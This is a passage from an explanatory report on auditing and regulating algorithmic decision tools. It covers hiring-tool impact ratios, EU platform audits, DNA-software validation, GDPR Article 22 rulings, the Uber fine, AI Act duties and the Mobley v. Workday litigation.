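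An impact ratio compares groups, so even a separate audit of every position wouldn't show when the same person is rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended 4 per cent for none of them, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. One reason is that the company kept an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and reused them for later applications. By contrast, an experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies found about as many repeated rejections as independent decisions would produce.

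### Small samples

A ratio below 0.8 may also be due to chance. Suppose an employer's tool selects 45 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men. The rates are 22.5 and 30 per cent, and the ratio is 0.75. A standard approximation measures the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale:

standard error = √(1/45 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.17

The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.75 × *e*^(−1.96 × 0.17) to 0.75 × *e*^(1.96 × 0.17), or about 0.54 to 1.05. These results are consistent with a tool that strongly favours men or one that slightly favours women.

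The test that Bommasani and colleagues applied to each position leads to the same conclusion. It divides the difference between the two selection rates by the typical size of a difference due to chance, and treats a result of at least 1.96 as statistically significant. Here the result is about 1.7, so the position would not count as disadvantaging women. If the tool had selected 450 of 2,000 women and 600 of 2,000 men, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval would narrow to about 0.68 to 0.83, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap.

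A single ratio can therefore mislead in either direction. Suppose a tool selects men and women at the same true rate of 25 per cent, and an auditor tests it on 200 of each. In about one audit in five, one sex or the other will have a ratio below 0.8 by chance. The city's rules require the ratio but not a confidence interval, so readers must calculate one from the number of applicants in each group.

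### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. The auditors check a wide range of duties, such as reducing the spread of illegal content and protecting minors, and their reports go to the European Commission. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first round of reports, from late 2024, on four social media platforms. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. On three duties that involve algorithms, the auditors used quite different tests:

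| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of setting | Checked that the setting was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that the platform classified ages with reasonable accuracy, but published no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users gave; Meta showed no ads to those who said they were minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
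| Show no ads targeted by sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether the platform blocked forbidden keywords |

YouTube, Facebook and Instagram received positive conclusions, while TikTok received negative ones where its auditors admitted they could not check something. The difference may come from how much evidence each auditor demanded, so it does not necessarily show that TikTok complied less than the others.

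The auditors followed a general standard for assurance work and used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. Solarova and colleagues argue that these methods suit static systems. A company that requires two signatures on every payment in March probably still does in April. But a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from new data, and users change their behaviour in response to it, so a setting that worked on the day of the test may have little effect a month later. The platform's own explanations may also be wrong. One study that Solarova and colleagues cite included accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok still explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed them by saying they had "commented on similar videos".

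They suggest adding tests with simulated users over several weeks. For example, simulated 14- to 17-year-olds and young adults could watch videos on the same topics for 20 days, and an auditor could count the ads related to those topics. The method is sound, but their way of judging the results is flawed. They would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless minors see significantly fewer such ads than adults. With only a few accounts, chance could easily hide a real difference, and the auditor would then accuse a platform that complied. It would be safer to test directly whether the ads shown to minors depend on what those minors have watched.

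The criticism applies to only part of what these audits cover. Solarova and colleagues accept that document checks remain essential for duties such as security and content-moderation policy, which simulated users cannot test. They worked from the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also expect audit methods to develop in later rounds.

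### DNA software in criminal cases

Crime laboratories use *probabilistic genotyping software* to interpret DNA samples, often mixtures from several people. The software calculates a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

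An American laboratory must test software such as STRmix in its own setting before using it in casework. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat these tests as audits. They compared five reports on STRmix from four laboratories with ASB 018, a national standard published in 2020. Only one report contains a claim to follow the standard, and three predate it. All five could count as compliant under a generous reading of the requirements, even though the laboratories left important questions untested.

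One of these questions was how well analysts and software work together. An analyst must estimate how many people's DNA is in a mixture and enter that number into the software. Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland tested the software with the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. When New York City's laboratory used analysts' estimates, the estimate was too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and in several such cases the software's result wrongly favored the conclusion that a real contributor's DNA was absent. The laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but it did not test whether analysts do.

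Some audits also overlooked relatives, who share more DNA than strangers and so are more likely to produce a false match. Colorado and Maryland built mixtures to test this, while Palm Beach and New York described only mixtures with "varying" amounts of shared DNA.

None of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out any type of sample. Maryland reported that the software missed up to 16 per cent of true contributors in its tests and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but the laboratory had never said what rate would be unacceptable. Jin and colleagues trace such gaps to the wording of the standard, under which laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, but don't have to measure that effect or set a limit.

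These gaps can affect whether courts admit the evidence. In at least two cases, federal judges have excluded such software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested successfully. The defence cannot make that argument if the laboratory sets no range. In another case, a judge counted compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence, so a weak standard can help the prosecution more than no standard. Five reports are too few to show how common these gaps are, since 91 American laboratories use STRmix.

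### False assurance and dependent auditors

Critics use the term *audit washing* for audits that make an inadequate system look trustworthy, and the New York reports include some clear examples. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

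Auditors may be reluctant to fail a tool because they depend on the firms they examine. Platforms choose and pay their auditors under the Digital Services Act, and New York employers hire theirs. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Some of the DNA audits may not have been independent. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, the software's developer submitted the summary and data for the audit.

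No one knows how much this dependence distorts results. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution studies that found false data from both regulated companies and outside auditors, so the worry is reasonable. But even if every auditor were honest, New York could show the same run of good results because employers withhold bad audits. To separate the two explanations, a regulator could have a second auditor repeat a random sample of audits, including unpublished ones. Solarova and colleagues mention more far-reaching remedies, such as rotating audit firms or using publicly funded auditors.

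### The case for imperfect audits

Even a weak audit leaves a record that others can check. Because the city required auditors to report how many applicants they had left out, Gerchick and colleagues could show that missing data might change the results. The Comptroller could count possible breaches because the law specified what employers had to publish. In the DNA cases, the judges who excluded evidence relied on the laboratories' own tests.

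Audits may also lead organisations to examine the tools they use. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to help by making employers measure their tools' results and discuss whether they need the tools. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That isn't necessarily good for candidates, since human recruiters discriminate too and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them. Too few reports have been published to tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

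These benefits depend on readers treating an audit as limited evidence about certain cases. A judge or employer who thinks it certifies the tool may be worse off than with no audit. But legislators and standards bodies can fix many of the faults described here with existing methods. A standard for DNA software could require laboratories to state acceptable error rates before testing and to name the samples they will not analyse. New York could require audits of every tool that scores or ranks candidates, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result, and publish all the audits in one place.

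The city could also require separate ratios for each position, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. In the pooling example, even separate ratios for each employer would have been 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 1. But smaller groups of applicants produce wider intervals, so an auditor may have to collect several years of data on a position before its ratio is precise enough to be useful.

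## How does European law tie duties to the way a system is used?

New York's audit rule applies only if an employer gives enough weight to a tool's output. Europe has had a comparable test since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

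Because of the word "solely", whether Article 22 applies depends on what staff do. It applies if software rejects a loan application and sends the letter. It generally doesn't if a loan officer reads the same file and score and decides for herself. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token check is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements test whether a person really makes the decision, but that person can still decide badly.

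### When a credit score counts as a decision

The loan officer may have bought the score from another company. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German bank refused someone a loan after receiving information from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights of the factors secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

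In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while the agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain it.

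Suppose two banks buy the same score (the numbers are invented). Bank A refuses 98 per cent of applicants just below its cut-off and 10 per cent of those just above it. Bank B's figures are 35 and 30 per cent. Bank A clearly draws strongly on the score and Bank B probably doesn't, so the agency would have Article 22 duties towards Bank A's applicants but perhaps not towards Bank B's. The court set no percentage, and most lenders presumably fall between the two. Comparing people just either side of a cut-off, as Albright did with Kentucky defendants, would be a sensible way to measure how strongly a lender draws on the score.

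The agency can't make that comparison alone, because only the banks know whom they refused. So it has to either ask its customers how they use the score, restrict that use by contract, or assume that Article 22 always applies.

### What the scorer has to explain

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The judges suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much the result would have changed if the data had been different.

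If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in the explanation. National law cannot give trade secrets priority in every case.

The court's suggestion works well for explaining a score but less well for explaining a refusal. A credit agency can say that two more years at the same address would have raised a score from 540 to 580, but only the phone company knows whether it would have accepted a customer with a score of 580.

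### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026), this is the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, for example if they seemed to take detours to inflate fares or to accept trips they didn't intend to complete. Low customer ratings also led to suspension and, according to the authority, to permanent deactivation if the ratings stayed low.

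The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The decisions were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

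Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that few drivers were affected, since in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

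The maximum fine is 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that Uber's fine was about 46 per cent of that maximum. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, reports that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and that no court has yet made a final ruling.

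The authority found no human involvement, so its decision doesn't settle how much would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to answering that question in 2023, in a separate case that drivers brought against Uber. It found that staff were involved in some deactivations for alleged fraud, but that their role was little more than symbolic. Uber could lawfully have used the same software to flag the same drivers if someone with the power to disagree had reviewed the flags before Uber deactivated the drivers' accounts.

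### Proposed and adopted changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 not to be subject to fully automated significant decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The new text would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. A platform could then argue more easily that it needs automatic fraud checks to run its service, though it would still have to offer human intervention to drivers who asked for it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, amended the AI Act but did not change Article 22.

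The United Kingdom went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions on ordinary legal grounds, such as legitimate interests, but they must tell people about the decisions, let them respond to and contest each one, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings do not bind British courts because they came after the country left the EU.

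### What the provider says the system is for

The AI Act instead starts from the purpose that the provider gives the system. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the intended purpose as what the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and sales materials and statements. A salesperson's promise can therefore affect a product's legal status. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) warns that careless contracts or promotional materials could accidentally put a system in the high-risk category. For example, a general text-sorting program might be classed as high-risk because a brochure recommends it for shortlisting applicants.

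Providers must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, some recruiters will simply accept a tool's ranking even if the provider's instructions tell them to read every application. A provider could hardly call this unforeseeable after experiments like that of Wilson and colleagues, in which people largely adopted a biased tool's preferences.

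### Which systems are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations* gives CV screening and interview scoring as examples from employment. Software that sets petrol prices isn't on the list, even if it raises what drivers pay.

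A system with an Annex III purpose escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. It must also do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it
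- prepare for an assessment

But an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems*, a copy of the provision. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work, which is what most candidate-ranking tools do. A program that ranks applicants by suitability almost certainly won't qualify for an exception, though one that only checks whether they have attached a certificate may.

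A recruiter who really decides can therefore take a ranking tool outside Article 22, but the tool remains high-risk under the AI Act. It is high-risk even if recruiters ignore it, a practice that would exclude it from New York's law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat human involvement as an issue common to all the listed uses.

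The Act comes closer to Article 22 in its rules on police searches of recorded faces. Police may not rely solely on a match to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

### Data that fit the setting

The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended, addresses the problem of a model trained on one population and used on another. It requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect, as far as that purpose requires, the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to operate.

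A provider that sells a sepsis model for general hospitals might test it at hospitals with different mixes of patients (geographical and contextual differences). It would also want to know how often staff order blood tests (behavioural) and how the software receives images or records (functional). The Toronto kidney model failed because of a file format, which seems to be a functional difference. Amsterdam's 3,400 past investigations would have been hard to defend as representative of all welfare applicants.

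The provider's own description of the purpose limits the duty. A provider that promises a tool for every employer in Europe needs much broader data than one that promises one for German accountancy firms. This rewards honest limits on use, but it also lets a provider save money by writing a narrow description that it knows customers will ignore. The rule on foreseeable misuse should discourage that, though a regulator would have to show what the provider could have expected.

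Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for bias. Until 2026, the Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The amended Act extends this to deployers and to other systems, if using sensitive data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Deployers have no duty to look for bias, however, and other parties are not allowed to access the sensitive data. An outside auditor would therefore probably need an arrangement like the one in Amsterdam, where city staff ran the journalists' tests.

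### Feedback loops

The Act's rule on feedback loops applies only to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. *Article 15 accuracy robustness and cybersecurity* reproduces the rule, which is a duty to eliminate or reduce biased outputs that influence later inputs. The rule may not cover a provider that sells a fixed model and replaces it every year with one trained on its customers' latest records, because the model in use never learns. Those records would still reflect the scores of earlier models.

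Article 10 of the EU AI Act probably covers feedback loops in a fixed model. It requires a check for bias in the training data, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 15 also requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their environment, including from interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, which supports treating them as a robustness problem even when the model is fixed. But none of these rules requires the provider to test the system by leaving out some districts or applicants, which may be the only way to measure the loop.

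### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would fall under the last rule, and would need the technical documentation, testing and risk management that the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems.

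A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Suppose a hiring tool has a box where employers can describe their company. The provider presumably planned for employers to fill it in, so doing so is not a substantial modification, even though Karvonen and Marks found that such text can produce large gaps between groups. The provider should then have tested what happens when they do. An employer that retrains the tool on its own past hires has probably made a substantial modification, unless the provider planned for that too.

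The 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. The original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid these duties with a sentence in its terms, leaving the employer with a provider's duties and little of the information needed to carry them out. The amendments also made breaches of the duties to help punishable by fines, which for most duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

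### What deployers must do

Deployers have duties even if they don't change the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed.

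The Act counts a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident. A hiring tool that unlawfully discriminates could therefore trigger a report even if the software works as designed. But the employer will notice the discrimination only if it compares results by group, and its duty is to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions don't include such comparisons, the employer may never make them.

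Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs would help someone challenge a recent rejection, but six months is short for an audit of patterns. In Barcelona, the narrowing gap between men and women became visible over five years. The logs may also leave out what staff did with the output, such as why a recruiter passed over someone near the top of the list.

Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision. The deployer must give this explanation even if a human made the decision, so the right partly fills the gap left by Article 22. If the assessment fell under Annex III, the phone company would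 have to explain its refusal, just as the agency would have to explain its score.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe how they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, what could go wrong and who will oversee it. The duty falls on public bodies and private providers of public services, but not on ordinary private employers. It also falls on deployers of certain other systems, including banks that score credit and insurers that price life or health cover (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*).

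*Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* says that deployers may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, in similar cases, but must update it when something it describes changes. A new cut-off or a smaller investigation team should count as such a change if it alters whom the system affects or how staff oversee it.

The provider must keep monitoring a system after selling it. Article 72 requires a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Much of that information will have to come from customers. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for these plans, but the amended version requires only guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

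### One hiring tool and two employers

Suppose a vendor sells a tool for ranking applicants for office jobs at German companies, and the rules for Annex III systems already apply. An engineering firm in Munich uses it first, and then a public hospital in Lisbon buys it.

| Duty | In Munich | In Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable data, declared accuracy and monitoring after sale | Vendor | Vendor, for the purpose it has stated |
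| Following instructions, oversight, logs and monitoring in use | Firm | Hospital |
| Telling applicants about the tool | Firm | Hospital |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | Nobody | Hospital |
| Registering the use in the EU database | Nobody | Hospital |

If the hospital uses the tool to rank nurses, it breaks its duty to follow the instructions. Whether the hospital also becomes a provider is less clear. The tool was already high-risk, so the rule about making a system high-risk through a new purpose doesn't apply. The rule about substantial modification covers changes to the system, and the hospital has changed only how it is used. A regulator might read the text more broadly, but read literally, it may leave nobody responsible for checking that the tool's data suit Portuguese nurses. The hospital would clearly take over the vendor's duties if it retrained the tool on its own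 records and the vendor had not planned for this.

Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply differently to the two uses. If recruiters in Munich read every application while the hospital automatically rejects the bottom half, only the hospital's decisions are solely automated. The SCHUFA ruling might extend the duty to the vendor, but the company in that case calculated scores for its own business. A vendor that handles applicants' data only on an employer's instructions is less likely to count as the decision-maker, so the employer would normally carry the duty.

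### When the rules apply

These parts of the AI Act do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk products have moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. But a legislative text from the Council of the European Union (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July in the Official Journal. It was published on 24 July and took effect three days later.

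A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies in 2029. It also extends to all operators, so employers that buy the tool are exempt from the deployers' duties described above. Using the system on a new population, in a new country or for a new kind of job doesn't end the exemption, although any of these can change the results as much as a new design can. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, so the Lisbon hospital in the example would eventually have to comply, while a private clinic might never have to.

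### Was the delay justified?

The main argument for delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Many countries were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, says the postponement would prevent legal uncertainty. Parliament approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

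This is a good reason to delay requirements such as accuracy and robustness, because a company may not know which test will satisfy a regulator. It is a weaker reason to delay the duties to tell applicants about a system, keep its logs and give reviewers the authority to overrule it, because employers can do those things without a European standard. The delay also leaves people without these protections for another 16 months, or much longer if the exemption covers the tool used to assess them.

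Raposo (2026) objects from the other side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. In her view, the EU has only given itself more time. She has a point that a later deadline doesn't make a difficult requirement clearer, so much depends on whether the remaining standards arrive before December 2027.

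### Can a provider foresee every setting?

Providers can reasonably object that they can't test a system in every setting where someone might use it. In the hiring experiments with language models, small changes to a prompt altered the results, which supports this objection. A vendor also can't know how many investigators a city will employ next year or what software a customer's competitors will buy.

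The Act requires providers to prepare only for the purpose they have chosen and for misuse they could reasonably expect, and deployers have to watch for the rest. This division makes sense, since an employer knows its own applicants and staff better than the provider does. It works badly when the provider describes the setting vaguely. If the instructions read only "for use in recruitment, with human oversight", an employer can't tell whether anyone has tested the system for the employer's particular use.

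A useful standard would require providers to list their test conditions, such as countries, jobs, cut-offs and prompts, and the results for each. The vendor in the example could then report that it had tested the tool on German office jobs, with recruiters interviewing the top 20 per cent. The hospital in Lisbon would know before buying the tool that the vendor had not tested it on nursing jobs.

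## Who is responsible when a supplier's tool does harm in a customer's hands?

Suppose the Lisbon hospital's ranking tool wrongly puts good nurses at the bottom of the list, and they don't get interviews. The vendor, the hospital and the recruiter can each make a fair point in their own defence. The vendor can say that it sold a tool for German office jobs. The hospital can say that it had no way to inspect the model. The recruiter can say that she followed the ranking as her manager expected.

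Philosophers speak of the *problem of many hands* when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems fully responsible for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning worsens this old problem with software by adding people who collect data, label it and build shared components. The paper argues that it is also harder to establish accountability when companies treat errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer, and firms claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

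Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, add that each organisation in the chain usually knows only its direct suppliers and customers. They call the limit of what it can see its *accountability horizon*. In hiring, the chain might look like this:

| Who | What they control | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Whose careers the records cover | Which products use the records |
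| Provider | The model, its tests and its default settings | What recruiters do with the scores |
| Deployer | The job ad, the cut-off and the staff | The training data and other customers' results |
| Recruiter | The decision on one applicant | Patterns across many applicants |

The recruiter who uses a hiring tool has the least control over it but is the easiest to find when it does harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, when it was actually stuck open. Much of the blame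 went to human error, though the operators had not designed the panel.

### The setting in disparate impact law

American disparate impact law already takes the setting into account, because a claimant must show how a particular practice affects a particular group of applicants. The Supreme Court established the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In that state, 34 per cent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The company couldn't show that the requirements were related to doing the jobs well. The diploma rule might have had no unequal effect in a state with equal graduation rates, and it might have been lawful for a job that needed the schooling.

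The claimant normally has to identify the specific practice that causes the disparity, though a court may treat a process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts. The choice of practice matters because one step can disadvantage a group that does well in the final results. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, against 80 per cent of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that these final figures were no defence against claims by people the test had excluded.

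In race and sex discrimination cases, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary. In age cases, the employer needs to show only that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier. Either defence depends on the job, so a vendor that has to justify a tool in court may need to do so for thousands of jobs it has never examined.

### Mobley v. Workday

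Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and said that every employer had rejected him. He sued only the supplier, not the employers. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes the case as the first to challenge AI screening software so broadly.

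Federal discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. In January 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it didn't allege enough facts to place Workday in any of these groups. She let him file a new one, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, then filed a brief supporting him.

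On 12 July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), this requires employers to have delegated to Workday functions they would traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency because the complaint did not show that it recruited people for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

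See and Tyman (2024) explain how Judge Lin distinguished agents from ordinary software in *Mobley v. Workday*. An employer that sorts applicants with a spreadsheet has not delegated anything to the spreadsheet's maker. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others by criteria the employer had not set. He received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Lin accepted this as a sign of automation, but See and Tyman point out that an employer's own simple rule, such as a minimum qualification, would produce a rejection just as quickly.

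Lin was also worried about a gap in the law. She imagined a vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and without the agent theory nobody could be held liable for the vendor's intentional discrimination. The graduates could still sue the employers for disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent, but each graduate would first have to work out that the software was the cause.

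On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applications since 24 September 2020. Applicants must have been "denied" a recommendation, meaning that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. In July 2025 Lin added applicants screened by HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

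In a further ruling on 6 March 2026, Lin widened the case by holding that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026). The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thinks commentators exaggerated the ruling's importance, and notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts and regulators have accepted such claims for years. That is true of some courts, but because courts disagree, the whole age claim could fail on appeal. Workday asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, and Lin refused because it would not end the case sooner, as Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

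On 22 June she let people who live and applied for jobs outside California pursue claims under the state's discrimination law. The applicants had alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also rejected the argument that Workday can be liable only if its customer is. Under a 2023 decision of California's Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. A Texan turned down by a firm in Ohio might have a claim against the supplier under a California law that doesn't bind the firm.

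### One recommendation system or thousands of uses?

Workday mainly argued that employers choose whether to switch the AI features on and whether to pay attention to them, a point familiar from studies of these systems in use. It also argued that the effects of one feature, which the applicants say learns from a company's existing staff, would depend on who already works there. Workday therefore held that there was no common policy for a court to judge.

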